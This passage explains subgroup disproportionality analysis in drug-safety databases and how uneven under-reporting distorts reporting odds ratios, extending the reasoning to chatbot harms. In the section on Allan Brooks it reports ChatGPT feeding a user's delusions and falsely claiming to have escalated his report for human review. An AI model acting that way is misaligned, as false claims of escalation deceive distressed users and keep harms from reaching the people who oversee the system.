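The ceftriaxone signal came from the broadest published search of this kind. In *Risk Factor Considerations in Statistical Signal Detection*, Sandberg, Taavola and colleagues (2020) screened 15.4 million VigiBase reports, received up to August 2017, for groups at higher risk. They divided the reports by age, sex, body mass index, pregnancy, underlying condition, reporting country and world region. They used country and region mainly as proxies for genetic differences between populations.

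Within each subgroup, the team calculated the number of reports expected for every pair of drug and harm:

E = (subgroup's reports on the drug × subgroup's reports of the harm) / all the subgroup's reports

A pair had to meet two conditions. The harm had to be over-reported with the drug in the subgroup but not in the database as a whole. To limit false alarms, the researchers required the 99.9 per cent interval of the subgroup's IC to lie above zero, or the 99 per cent interval if the pattern appeared in two related subgroups, such as two age bands. The ratio of observed to expected reports also had to be about twice as high in the subgroup as in everyone else. They measured this with a counterpart to the ratio of RORs:

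ICΔ = log₂ [(O + ½) / (E × O′/E′ + ½)]

O and E are the observed and expected counts in the subgroup, and O′ and E′ are the totals for the other subgroups. An ICΔ of 1 means a twofold difference.

The researchers then removed pairs that could not support a comparison, such as those in which the subgroup accounted for at least 80 per cent of reports for either the drug or the harm. They ranked the rest with a scoring model that gives higher scores to pairs with recent, detailed reports from several countries. In a second phase, they kept only serious harms and dropped the subgroups defined by body mass index, pregnancy and underlying condition.

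Teams of doctors, pharmacists and data scientists reviewed the 354 highest-ranked signals. They selected 19 for a detailed assessment, which included reading the individual reports, and published seven.

| Group | Drug and reaction | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 75 and over | Ceftriaxone, hepatitis | The body clears the drug more slowly |
| Aged 75 and over | Levofloxacin, muscle jerks | Kidney impairment and nervous-system conditions |
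| Women | Omalizumab, anaphylactic shock | Greater sensitivity, possibly because of oestradiol |
| Men | Aflibercept, blood clots in the legs and lungs | Lower levels of the protein that the drug blocks |
| Obese adults | Esomeprazole, breast growth in men | More oestrogen, which the drug may also stop the body breaking down |
| Underweight adults | Selegiline, low blood sugar | Low weight is already a risk factor |
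| People in Asia | Glibenclamide, palpitations | Common gene variants that slow the drug's breakdown |

In six of the seven cases, doctors already knew that the drug could cause the reaction, and only the group was new. The explanations are hypotheses. For aflibercept, an analysis during clinical development had found that sex had no clinically relevant effect on the amount of free drug in the blood.

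The 2 per cent success rate matches the centre's experience with ordinary drug signals, so splitting the reports into groups did not make the search unusually wasteful. Reviewers rejected the other signals for several reasons. Doctors in one country had probably been monitoring a drug closely, which produced extra reports. Women's reports about another drug included many overdoses, suicide attempts and complaints about switching brands. Sometimes one group was more likely to take a second drug known to cause the harm. Reviewers also checked whether related harms showed the same pattern. They doubted one signal in women because other symptoms of the same allergic reaction showed no similar excess.

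All these checks require someone who understands the drug and can read the reports. Sandberg and colleagues found signals about subgroups harder to assess than ordinary ones. They found nothing worth publishing among the 60 signals they reviewed for underlying conditions or the 32 for pregnancy. They attribute this partly to poor data and don't conclude that these factors are unimportant.

They also question their own rule that a harm must not be over-reported in the database as a whole. The rule excludes any harm that a drug causes in every group but more often in one. It would be a poor choice for chatbots, because if self-harm were over-reported among all of a chatbot's users, and even more so in one age group, the search would discard that pairing of chatbot and harm.

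### How well splitting works

Dauner, Heitlage and colleagues, in *Performance of subgrouped proportional reporting ratios* (2023), tested whether calculating PRRs within subgroups improves ordinary signal detection. They used FAERS reports from January 2015 to September 2017 and compared the subgroup results with the crude PRR for everyone. The crude analysis produced 58 signals. Splitting by age produced 78 (34.5 per cent more), and splitting by sex produced 67 (15.5 per cent more). Both also raised sensitivity, the share of real side effects that the method detects, and precision, the share of its signals that are real.

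The improvement started from a low base. The best method, splitting by age, had a c-statistic of 0.468, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The c-statistic measures how well a method separates real side effects from false ones. The study also tested whether splitting helps find harmful drug-reaction pairs. A signal that appears only among older patients may correctly identify a drug's side effect even if older patients are not at higher risk.

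Lu and colleagues tested methods designed for that second question. They took report counts from FAERS and simulated 500,000 datasets in which no drug affected the sexes differently. A sound test should find a false difference in no more than 5 per cent of such datasets. For harms with many reports, the test based on the PRR found at least one in 34 per cent of datasets, and the test based on the ROR in 27 per cent. Two alternatives, a likelihood ratio test and a simpler test of proportions, stayed below 5 per cent. An analyst who uses the PRR or ROR to compare groups therefore cannot assume that a 5 per cent threshold limits false alarms to 5 per cent.

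The better tests gave some believable results on real reports. Of 12 painkillers, four showed a difference between the sexes in reports of liver damage. The difference was clearest for acetaminophen (paracetamol), with 1,789 reports from women and 1,032 from men. Other research has also found more acetaminophen liver injury in women.

When Lu and colleagues compared liver damage with each drug's other harms, 24 of 596 drugs stood out for differences between men and women. Leuprolide ranked first, with liver damage in 2.9 per cent of men's reports and 0.4 per cent of women's. Sandberg and colleagues had rejected a signal for the same drug (also called leuprorelin) because men take it for prostate cancer and women for endometriosis, so the disease could explain the difference. Even when a test controls for chance, its top-ranked result can still be misleading for reasons like this.

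### What splitting costs

The most obvious drawback of comparing subgroups is that each one has fewer reports. Even if the other cells of the table are large, an ordinary ROR of 2 needs about 8 reports of the harm before its confidence interval lies entirely above 1. A ratio of RORs of 2 needs about 16 in each group. *Risk of neutropenia associated with Sacituzumab govitecan* (2026) reports separate RORs by group for a cancer drug and a shortage of white blood cells. The interval for women, based on 450 reports, runs from 17 to 21. For men, with 29 reports, it runs from 15 to 32, and for minors, with four, from 2.6 to 20. The ROR for minors is the lowest of the three, but four reports are too few to show whether minors are at lower risk.

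Lu and colleagues dropped every comparison with fewer than five reports in any cell, because including them made the results extremely inaccurate. A rule like this removes rare harms in small groups first.

Splitting the data also multiplies the number of comparisons. If an analyst repeated the earlier screen of 100,000 unrelated pairs in each of eight age groups, and every group had enough reports, false alarms would rise from about 2,500 to about 20,000. Using the 99.9 per cent intervals that Sandberg and colleagues used would reduce them to about 400. Hopstadius and Norén (2012), in *Robust discovery of local patterns*, estimated that over half of the subgroup associations from a naive search of VigiBase were spurious. When they used wider intervals and also looked for associations that reappeared in another part of the data, such as a different time period, they found 14,600 associations,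 of which an estimated 2.2 per cent were spurious.

Repeating a finding in another part of the same database protects against chance, but not against a bias that affects both parts. Stricter thresholds also miss real signals, particularly in groups with few reports. *Disproportionality Analysis and Characterisation of Medication Errors in EudraVigilance*, a 2025 study of the European Medicines Agency's database, applied one threshold to every group and found 749 signals among women and 84 among babies under a month old. These counts do not show that newborns are at lower risk of medication errors.

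An analyst can compare groups only if the reports record the relevant detail. Of the 266,429 insomnia reports that Wang and colleagues studied, 7.9 per cent lacked the patient's sex, 35.4 per cent the age and 61.3 per cent the weight. Lu and colleagues discarded reports with a missing sex or age before each comparison, which is harmless only if the discarded reports resemble the rest. They also note that race and ethnicity are often unavailable. The problem would be worse with the Human Line Project's accounts of harm from chatbots, because an analysis by gender would have to discard 105 of the 185.

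Sometimes researchers infer a missing detail. VigiBase has no single field for pregnancy, so Sandberg and colleagues wrote rules to find it in the medical history, test results and narratives. The rules missed some pregnancies, which left pregnant women in the group meant to exclude them. The rules also misclassified some women who had not been pregnant when they took the drug.

Narrowing the reports also changes the comparison group. Tisagenlecleucel, the leukaemia treatment, has 70 reports of anaemia in VigiBase against 23 expected. Because leukaemia itself causes anaemia, Fusaroli and colleagues looked only at reports about leukaemia patients and found 33 reports against 36 expected. But narrowing the reports had made masking worse, because about a third of the remaining comparison reports concerned three other drugs associated with anaemia, which raised the expected count and could have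 hidden a real effect.

A subtler error, collider bias, occurs when an analyst selects reports by something that both the product and the harm affect. Pembrolizumab, a cancer drug known to damage the heart, has 359 reports of heart failure against 152 expected. When Fusaroli and colleagues kept only reports marked as serious, the excess disappeared, with 261 reports against 291 expected. Reports of heart failure are usually marked as serious, whatever the drug. For most drugs, the filter removes many reports of minor complaints, so heart failure makes up a larger share of the rest. But people taking pembrolizumab already have cancer, and even their minor complaints often appear in reports marked as serious. The filter removes a smaller share of their reports, so heart failure no longer looks unusually common.

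Age and sex are safer ways to divide reports than seriousness, hospital treatment or the other harms a person reports, because neither the drug nor the harm changes a person's age or sex. For example, an analyst who kept only chatbot reports that mentioned a hospital stay could miss a harm that one chatbot caused. This could happen if that chatbot attracted people who were already unwell, because their reports would mention hospital for many different reasons.

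## Whose harms go unreported?

Every search for a group at higher risk starts from reported harms, which for medicines are a small minority of the harms that occur.

To measure under-reporting, researchers closely monitor the patients of a hospital or general practice, list the side effects they find, and check how many reached the voluntary reporting system. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94 per cent. At that rate, the reporting systems received about one reaction in 17.

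In the middle half of the studies, the under-reporting rate lay between 82 and 98 per cent, so the share of cases that were reported varied ninefold, from 18 per cent down to 2. The 12 reports of liver injury for the invented drug X would represent about 67 injuries at 18 per cent and 600 at 2 per cent. An analyst therefore can't correct a count by always multiplying it by 17.

The reports are not a random sample of all harms. If they were, their low number would matter less, because each harm's share of the reports would roughly match its share of all harms.

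### Which harms arrive

Serious harms are more likely to reach the database, but many still don't. In *Yellow Card*, an appeal for more reports to the UK's voluntary scheme, the medicines regulator estimates that it receives reports of 10 per cent of serious reactions and 2 to 4 per cent of the rest. In the general practice studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, the median under-reporting rate was 95 per cent for all reactions and 80 per cent for the more serious ones. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was still 95 per cent.

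Even life-threatening reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin detach. Canada's national monitoring programme received reports of only 4 per cent of 674 episodes over six years. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6 per cent of 81 severe skin reactions.

The reporting rate also varies between reactions within a single class of drug. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) compared FAERS reports with the number of known reactions expected from each drug's usage. For statins, the share of expected reactions that were reported ranged from roughly 0.01 to 44 per cent. For some reactions to biological drugs, it exceeded 100 per cent. A true reporting rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so some of the expected numbers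 must be too low or some of the reports must not be real cases.

New drugs attract more reports partly because reporting guidance sets a lower threshold for them. AWTTC's *Yellow Card reporting for healthcare professionals* says British health professionals should report every suspected reaction to a drug with a black triangle, the mark for new medicines. For established drugs, the University of Leeds' *How do you report adverse drug reactions?* tells students to report serious reactions. Someone following both instructions would therefore report a headache only if the drug was new.

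Some people don't report harms because they never notice any. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a survey of 132 health professionals, 38 per cent of whom admitted they had not always reported the reactions they suspected. But of the 55 who had never sent a report, 43 said they would have done so if they had ever suspected a reaction. Either their patients had no adverse reactions, or they failed to recognise them.

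### Women and men

In *Reported adverse drug reactions in women and men* (2019), Watson and colleagues found that women and girls were the patients in 60.1 per cent of the 15 million VigiBase reports that give the patient's sex. They were the majority in every region and for every type of reporter. The gap appears in the 12 to 17 age group and is widest between 18 and 44, and hormonal contraceptives do not explain it. Reports about men more often describe serious or fatal reactions.

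American reports show almost the same split. The counts in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, taken in March 2026, give a female share of 60.2 per cent among drug reports with a known sex. One report in eight did not state sex, so the female share of all reports could be anywhere from 53 to 65 per cent.

Women might take more medicines, suffer more harm from the same medicines, or be more willing to report harm. Some evidence supports each explanation.

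Differences in drug use seem to account for much of the gap. *Adverse Drug Events by Sex After Adjusting for Baseline Rates* (Rushovich, Gompers and colleagues, 2023) matched FAERS reports on 356 drugs with a national survey of who takes them. Before adjustment for drug use, the model estimated that 45.1 per cent more side effects were reported for women than for men. After adjustment, the estimate fell to 15.0 per cent more, with an interval from 15.8 per cent fewer to 57.6 per cent more, so both no difference and a large one remain plausible.

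A clear gap can remain for particular drugs, even when women and men account for nearly equal shares of reports. *Sex Differences in Reported Adverse Drug Reactions to Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme Inhibitors* found that women accounted for 52 per cent of Dutch reports about ACE inhibitors, but that their reporting rate was 1.31 times men's (interval 1.27 to 1.35) after correcting for prescriptions.

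Women may also suffer more harm, because the same dose often leads to higher or longer-lasting levels of a drug in their blood. *Sex differences in pharmacokinetics predict adverse drug reactions in women* (Zucker and Prendergast, 2020) found differences in that direction for 52 of 59 drugs whose side effects other researchers had compared between the sexes in clinical studies. Reports in VigiBase were a poor guide to those clinical findings, since the balance between the sexes in the reports matched the clinical difference for only 33 of the 59 drugs.

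The argument that readiness to report contributes to the sex gap in reports comes mainly from Lee, Rushovich and colleagues (2023), in *A Gender Hypothesis of sex disparities in adverse drug events*. They argue that social factors can widen or narrow the gap at every step towards a report. American women see doctors more often than men do, so they receive more prescriptions and have more chances to mention a side effect. Clinicians may take a woman's complaint less seriously. The same weight gain may distress a woman more than a man, and poverty or violence may have damaged her health before she took any drug. The team used these factors to predict which FAERS reports would lean most towards women, then checked the predictions against 11.4 million reports from 2014 to 2022.

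| Side effects in FAERS, 2014–2022 | Share in women and girls |
|---|---|
| All | 63% |
| All, from health professionals | 56% |
| With a serious outcome, from other reporters | 60% |
| With a serious outcome, from health professionals | 52% |
| Death | 47% |
| Hair loss | 89% |
| "Weight increased" | 68% |
| "Abnormal weight gain" | 13% |
| Decreased libido | 34% |
| Sexual dysfunction | 23% |

Most of the table fits the predictions. Many people regard balding as a normal part of ageing in men, so a man whose hair thins may see nothing to report. A death will probably attract attention whoever has died, while whether a headache gets reported depends much more on the patient's habits.

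However, each row has other possible explanations. Women may really lose more hair from medicines, for instance because of breast cancer drugs. The two terms for weight gain mean nearly the same thing, yet one skews toward women and the other toward men. Neither biology nor attitudes to weight could easily explain that difference, which presumably comes from who sent the reports and which drugs they were about.

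The split by reporter is also doubtful. Lee and colleagues attribute just over 4 per cent of reports to health professionals, whereas the 2026 count from the FDA's dashboard puts the share at 48.8 per cent. Many doctors' reports reach the FDA through drug companies, and these were probably not counted as coming from health professionals. Lee and colleagues present their results as exploratory. *Exploring the Contributions of Gendered Social Factors to Sex Disparities* (Gompers, Rushovich and colleagues, 2026) still describes the role of these social factors as underexplored.

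The biggest problem for a subgroup signal would be if people's willingness to report varied with the harm as well as with their sex, as the hair-loss reports may show.

### Age, income, language and country

Reports that patients and carers send directly to the FDA can include an address, so researchers can compare places even when the reports describe the patient poorly. In *Sociodemographic Characteristics of Adverse Event Reporting in the USA*, Muñoz, Dal Pan and colleagues (2024) calculated reporting rates for American counties from 2011 to 2015. The quarter of counties with the highest rates sent more than 17.6 reports per 100,000 residents over the five years, and the lowest quarter sent 5.5 or fewer.

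The team then estimated how the reporting rate varied with each county characteristic, holding the others, including drug use, constant. Each extra percentage point of residents aged 18 or under multiplied the rate by 0.966, which compounds to 29 per cent fewer reports over ten points. Ten points more residents with limited English went with 20 per cent fewer reports, and ten points more American Indian or Alaska Native residents with 9 per cent fewer. Ten points more residents aged 65 or over went with 27 per cent more reports. Richer counties and those with a higher proportion of women also reported more.

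Reporting rates were not necessarily higher in places with worse health. In Texas, many of the counties with the lowest rates lay along the Mexican border. According to FDA's *Sociodemographic Characteristics of Adverse Event Reporting*, these counties generally had the state's highest proportions of Hispanic residents and people in fair or poor health, and its lowest proportion of people proficient in English. The agency suggests that people there may not know about the reporting system or may be unsure how to use it.

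County figures don't show which residents reported. A county with many children might send few reports because adults there report less, because children take different medicines, or because nobody reports what happens to the children. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills points out that the researchers could not identify any reports from 19.5 per cent of counties. Direct reports, even including those from health professionals, made up only about 6 per cent of FAERS between 2016 and 2020.

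That last figure comes from *Evaluation of a natural language processing tool for extracting gender, weight, ethnicity* (Dang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which also shows why researchers have to fall back on counties. Of 15.3 million FAERS reports received up to 2020, 99.4 per cent lacked the patient's ethnicity and 99.2 per cent lacked the patient's race. The FDA's forms had no separate field for either before 2016, and in 2022 the electronic system that companies use still had none. Software that searched the reports' narratives for the missing details reduced the number of reports without ethnicity or race by less than 4 per cent, because reporters had rarely mentioned them.

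Hospitals usually record patients' race, and their staff file voluntary reports when something goes wrong. *Race Differences in Reported Harmful Patient Safety Events* found a higher proportion of white patients than expected in one American health system's reports. In an obstetrics and gynaecology department, *Observed Versus Expected Distribution of Patient Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity* found that Asian patients appeared in 4.3 per cent of 2,405 reports, against an expected 5.5 per cent, and found no significant difference for the other racial and ethnic groups. Neither comparison can show whether a group with fewer reports than expected suffered fewer harms or had fewer of its harms reported.

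Both the number of reports and their content vary between countries. Dhakal (2025), in *Global Reporting Patterns of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions*, compared VigiBase reporting rates with an inequality-adjusted index of health, education and income. The index accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in reporting rates between countries. In the most developed countries, women made up 61 per cent of reports, and patients and other consumers sent 47 per cent. In the least developed countries, these figures were 51 per cent and 14 per cent.

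Differences in medicines and in patients' ages may explain some of that shift in the female share. Still, the share falls from 61 to 51 per cent when the setting changes, so it is not fixed by women's biology or habits. The share of reports that come from consumers also changes over time. British patients have been able to report since 2005, and by 2022 they and other members of the public sent 23 per cent of reports, excluding those about Covid vaccines, according to Cave in *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated*.

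The countries that submit the most reports also leave out more information. The patient's age was missing from 36 per cent of reports in the most developed group of countries, compared with 9 per cent in the least developed. A large database can therefore be poorly suited to studying subgroups.

### From patients to users of AI

None of these percentages applies to AI. To measure under-reporting for a chatbot, researchers would have to follow a sample of users, record the harms they suffered, and then look for those harms in complaint files.

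The gaps in reporting between groups may even run in the opposite direction for AI harms. Women account for three in five drug reports, and counties with older residents send more reports. But Reddit, the largest source of public accounts of AI harm, leans young and male. A 17-year-old who would never fill in a government form might readily post about a chatbot. How likely people are to report harm depends on the channel as well as the group, so the county figures are weak evidence that teenagers under-report harm from AI.

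In the Human Line Project's accounts from chatbot users and their relatives, relatives described a loss of insight more often than the users did, which suggests that a delusion can keep someone from reporting it. If so, a delusion is most likely to go unreported when the person lives alone and does not recover, though nobody has measured this in these accounts.

In the same collection, only one of the accounts by relatives, partners and friends clearly concerns a minor. A parent often gives a child medicine and watches for a reaction, but may never see the child's conversations with a chatbot. That would explain the low number, but so would few parents having come across the form, or fewer harms among children. Children who report for themselves face other obstacles, such as having to admit that they gave a false age to open the account.

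The other barriers are inferences, some with better support than others. A user who receives bad medical or legal advice may never find out it was bad, and the Finnish survey suggests that even trained people overlook harms. The problem could be worse for people who use a chatbot in a language it handles poorly, because they may have no better answer to compare with. Those who do notice may face a complaint form in English. The lower reporting rates in counties where more people have limited English make a language barrier plausible for AI but do not demonstrate one.

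Shame probably also keeps some people from reporting harm. Some chatbot harms involve sexual conversations, romantic attachment to a program, or beliefs that later seem absurd. In the drug reports, the balance between the sexes can change sharply when the side effect is sexual, but the reports do not show how much of that change is due to embarrassment. For AI, any estimate of how large this effect is, or which groups it affects most, is a guess.

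Drugs are a weaker comparison for algorithms that people don't see. Patients usually know they have taken a medicine, but a person refused a loan or a job interview may not know that software played a part in the decision, and so can't report it as a harm from AI. The complaints that do arrive will tend to come from people who had some way of finding out, perhaps through a lawyer or a campaign group. This is an inference from how such systems work, with no measurements to support it.

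### Allan Brooks's report

A chatbot can also obstruct a report by pretending to send it. In May 2025, during an episode that lasted nearly a month, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that when Brooks realised none of it was true and tried to warn OpenAI, ChatGPT pretended to send his report.

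Brooks first told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about the conversation. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the matter for internal review. When he doubted this, it told him that his signs of distress had set off an automatic alert and that it had triggered another manually. A few hours later he asked about progress, and it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident.

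ChatGPT had invented all of this. OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience", and offered the transcripts. After an automated screening message, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it stored. He answered that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the company's safety or legal staff. He then received a general explanation of why chatbots make mistakes and a suggestion to press the thumbs-down button on bad answers. He wrote a third time, with files of excerpts, and again nobody engaged with the details.

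Brooks was an unusually good source by the standards of drug reporting. He had recognised the harm, identified the product, kept a complete record and persisted after several useless replies. A user who believed ChatGPT's first assurance that it had filed a report would have stopped there. Patients may forget to report a drug's harm or decide not to, but drug reporting has no equivalent of a product that falsely claims to have filed the report.

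OpenAI confirmed what ChatGPT could not do, but Brooks's case alone does not show how often users receive such assurances or which users believe them. Adler mentions another distressed user, who had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025.

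## What does uneven reporting do to a subgroup ratio?

A reporting system that receives 2 per cent of all harms can give the same reporting odds ratio as one that receives every harm, or a ratio three times too high. The ratio is unchanged if reporting varies only with the group or only with the harm, but it can be distorted if reporting varies with a particular combination of the two.

Take one chatbot and two harms. Sometimes the chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, and sometimes it gives bad factual advice. For each harm, the number of reports to expect from a group is

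expected reports = users × harm rate × reporting probability

The reporting probability covers every step between the harm and the database. It is low if people fail to recognise a harm, and also if they recognise it and keep quiet. For teenagers and adults, the expected reports are:

| | Encouragement of self-harm | Bad factual advice |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | a₁ = N₁ × h₁ × p₁ | b₁ = N₁ × k₁ × q₁ |
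| Adults | a₂ = N₂ × h₂ × p₂ | b₂ = N₂ × k₂ × q₂ |

N is the number of users, h and k are the rates of the two harms, and p and q are the probabilities that someone reports them. The between-group ROR is (a₁/b₁) / (a₂/b₂). N₁ appears in both of the teenagers' cells and N₂ in both of the adults', so the numbers of users cancel:

ROR = [(h₁/k₁) / (h₂/k₂)] × [(p₁/q₁) / (p₂/q₂)]

The first bracket contains only harm rates and the second only reporting probabilities. When the second bracket equals 1, the ROR is what it would be if people reported everything.

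If teenagers report every harm half as often as adults, p₁ and q₁ are both halved and their ratio does not change. If people of all ages report self-harm four times as readily as bad advice, p/q is 4 in both groups and the second bracket is again 1. The bracket differs from 1 only when the relative gap between the groups' reporting rates is wider for one harm than for the other.

Van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues derived the same result for drug reports in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems* (2002). They split under-reporting into a general part, a part for the drug, one for the reaction, and one for that drug and reaction together, and found that only the joint part biases the ROR. Their example is hair loss, which is common in chemotherapy patients but rarely reported because they and their doctors accept it. Terbinafine, an antifungal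 drug that people usually take for the look of their nails, causes hair loss less often, yet Dutch reporters mention it fairly often. The joint part appears to the fourth power in their notation because they spread it over all four cells of the table, so a factor of only 1.2 in each cell is enough to double the ratio.

Fusaroli and colleagues also expect reporting differences to cancel out if they depend only on the drug or only on the reaction. They write that the method assumes, among other things, that reporting is even across groups and across drug-reaction pairs, and they think these assumptions rarely hold.

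### Ten million teenagers and ninety million adults

Suppose the chatbot has 10 million teenage users and 90 million adult users. It encourages 1 user in 10,000 to self-harm and gives bad factual advice to 1 in 1,000. Adults report 4 per cent of the self-harm cases and 1 per cent of the bad advice. Teenagers report both at half the adult rate.

If the harm rates are the same at all ages, 1,000 teenagers encounter encouragement of self-harm, which produces 20 reports, and 10,000 get bad advice, which produces 50. Among adults, 9,000 cases of encouragement of self-harm produce 360 reports, and 90,000 cases of bad advice produce 900. The table below keeps the adult numbers fixed and changes only the teenagers' circumstances.

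| What is different for teenagers | Self-harm reports | Bad-advice reports | ROR (95% interval) | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except half the reporting | 20 | 50 | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.7) | 1.0 |
| Self-harm is truly twice as common | 40 | 50 | 2.0 (1.3 to 3.1) | 1.56 |
| Publicity triples their self-harm reporting | 60 | 50 | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 1.91 |
| Every harm is truly twice as common | 40 | 100 | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.5) | 1.0 |

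If harm is equally common in both groups, the ROR is 1, even though the database has missed 98 per cent of the teenagers' self-harm cases and 99.5 per cent of their bad-advice cases. If self-harm really is twice as common among teenagers, the ROR is correctly 2.

Uniform under-reporting still makes the ratio less precise. If everyone reported a tenth as often, teenagers would file 4 reports of the doubled harm and 5 of other harms, and adults would file 36 and 90. The ROR would still be 2, but its interval would run from 0.5 to 7.9.

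Publicity produces the largest ROR in the table without any extra harm. That ROR also has the highest lower limit, because the additional reports make the estimate more precise. Any threshold between 2 and 3 would flag the false signal and miss the true one. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that people generally take a higher ROR to mean a stronger association, which here would rank the false signal above the true one. The threefold rise in reporting is only an assumption, and it would take evidence to establish how much publicity changes reporting.

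Such distortions can be larger when reporting rates are low. In the publicity example, teenagers' reports triple because the share of self-harm cases they report rises from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. If they had already been reporting half of their cases, publicity could at most have doubled their reports.

The same counts, 40 self-harm reports and 50 bad-advice reports, would also arise if self-harm were no more common among teenagers than among adults, and teenagers reported it as readily as adults do (4 per cent) but still reported half as much bad advice. An analyst who had checked that both groups report self-harm equally well might wrongly take the ROR of 2 as sound. If instead self-harm were twice as common among teenagers but shame cut their reporting of it from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the counts would be 20 and 50 and the signal would vanish.

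The formula can be used to estimate how uneven reporting would have to be to explain a result away. Reporting alone would produce an ROR of 2 if the second bracket equalled 2, which in this example takes a change of two percentage points in how often teenagers report one harm. A much larger ratio is harder to attribute to reporting alone. Van der Heijden and colleagues make this argument about the painkiller diclofenac and severe allergic reactions, which have an ROR of 10.8 in Dutch reports. They accept that doctors may report this pairing unusually often but think it unlikely that this explains the whole association.

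### Harm across the board

In the last row of the table, the chatbot causes every type of harm twice as often in teenagers as in adults, yet the ROR is 1, just as doubling every harm to women left the ratios for drug X unchanged. The ROR would still be 1 if people reported every case, with 2,000 and 20,000 reports from teenagers and 9,000 and 90,000 from adults, so bad reporting is not the cause. Even with complete reporting, the between-group ROR compares only people who have suffered some harm.

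Comparing teenagers' share of reports with their share of users can in principle detect a general excess of harm, but it would fail here too. Teenagers send 140 of the 1,400 reports, or 10 per cent, which is the same as their share of users. They experience harm at twice the rate of other users but are half as likely to report it, so the two effects cancel out.

Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004), in *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio*, suggest treating the reporting database as the source for a case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with controls who do not. The controls are meant to show how common an exposure is in the population that the cases came from. In a comparison of age groups, reports of other harms serve as the controls, replacing the missing counts of teenage and adult users. Reports of bad advice are poor controls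 if the chatbot also gives teenagers more bad advice than adults.

A better comparison would be a complaint that affects both groups equally, perhaps slow service. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users in each group has that complaint, and teenagers report 0.5 per cent of cases while adults report 1 per cent. That gives 50 teenage and 900 adult reports. Comparing these with the 40 teenage and 360 adult reports of self-harm gives an ROR of 2, which reflects the doubled harm among teenagers.

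The choice assumes that slow service is as common for teenagers as for adults, and that teenagers under-report it by the same factor as they under-report self-harm. Neither assumption can be confirmed from the reports. The second is doubtful if parents report what happens to their children, since a parent who contacts a regulator about self-harm will probably not do so about a slow chatbot.

### When "all other harms" is a mixture

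Analysts usually compare a harm with all other reports in the database, which cover many kinds of harm with different reporting probabilities. These probabilities then cancel only if the groups also suffer the other harms in the same proportions.

Return to the example in which teenagers and adults suffer equal rates of self-harm and bad advice, and add billing disputes. Suppose these affect 1 adult in 1,000 but only 1 teenager in 10,000, because few teenagers pay for an account. Adults report 2 per cent of disputes and teenagers half as much, 1 per cent. This adds 1,800 reports from adults and 10 from teenagers. The comparison reports now number 2,700 for adults and 60 for teenagers, so the ROR is

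(20/60) / (360/2,700) = 2.5

with an interval from 1.5 to 4.2. The self-harm rate is the same in both groups, and teenagers report every harm exactly half as often as adults. The signal comes entirely from adults' arguments about money.

The ROR now also depends on how readily people report billing disputes. If adults reported 0.2 per cent of these disputes and teenagers 0.1 per cent, the ROR would fall to about 1.2. Fusaroli and colleagues describe a related problem called background dilution, in which a large number of unrelated reports lowers the expected count for a drug-reaction pair and makes the pair look disproportionately frequent.

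Extra complaints from teenagers have the opposite effect. Suppose self-harm is truly twice as common among them, and they file 40 reports about it and 50 about bad advice. The company then introduces an age check, and 50 teenagers complain that it has locked them out. Their comparison reports rise to 100, and the ROR falls from 2 to 1. *When to publish measures of disproportionality derived from spontaneous reporting databases?* (de Boer, 2011) describes this as one way to miss a real side effect of a drug. People report another reaction to the same drug so often that the ratio never crosses the threshold. An analyst can recalculate the ratio without the frequent complaint, but de Boer considers the choice of when to do so quite arbitrary.

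The PRR is more sensitive than the ROR to the mix of reports, because it divides by all of a group's reports, including those of the harm under study. The number of users and a group's general reluctance to report still cancel out, but how readily people in general report a particular harm does not. In the example, where self-harm is twice as common among teenagers, the PRR is 1.56. If people of all ages reported self-harm no more readily than bad advice, the PRR would be 1.83. If they reported it five times as readily as in the example, the PRR would be 1.2, because self-harm would make up most of the reports from both groups and leave little room for its share to differ between them. The ROR is 2 in all three cases.

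Michel and colleagues (2017), in *Post-marketing Disproportionality Analysis*, give an exact formula for this kind of bias when analysts compare two drugs. With age groups in place of drugs, it becomes

PRR = true rate ratio × (p₁/p₂) × (adult reports per user / teenage reports per user)

For the doubled harm, the true rate ratio is 2. Teenagers are half as likely as adults to report self-harm, so p₁/p₂ is 0.5. Adults send 14 reports per million users and teenagers send 9, a ratio of 1.56. The PRR is therefore 2 × 0.5 × 1.56 = 1.56. It equals the true ratio only if the last two terms multiply to 1, and Michel and colleagues see no reason to expect that in practice.

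In a two-by-two table, the PRR equals 1 whenever the ROR does, so choosing the ROR does not prevent false signals caused by publicity. The choice does matter for thresholds. The usual ROR rule would flag both the true doubling and the publicity effect in the four-row table, while the common rule that a PRR must reach 2 would flag neither.

### Comparing one chatbot with the others

The ratio of RORs cancels more of the distortion because it divides the ROR for one chatbot by the same ROR for other chatbots. If publicity makes teenagers three times as likely to report self-harm whichever chatbot they use, both RORs triple and their ratio stays the same.

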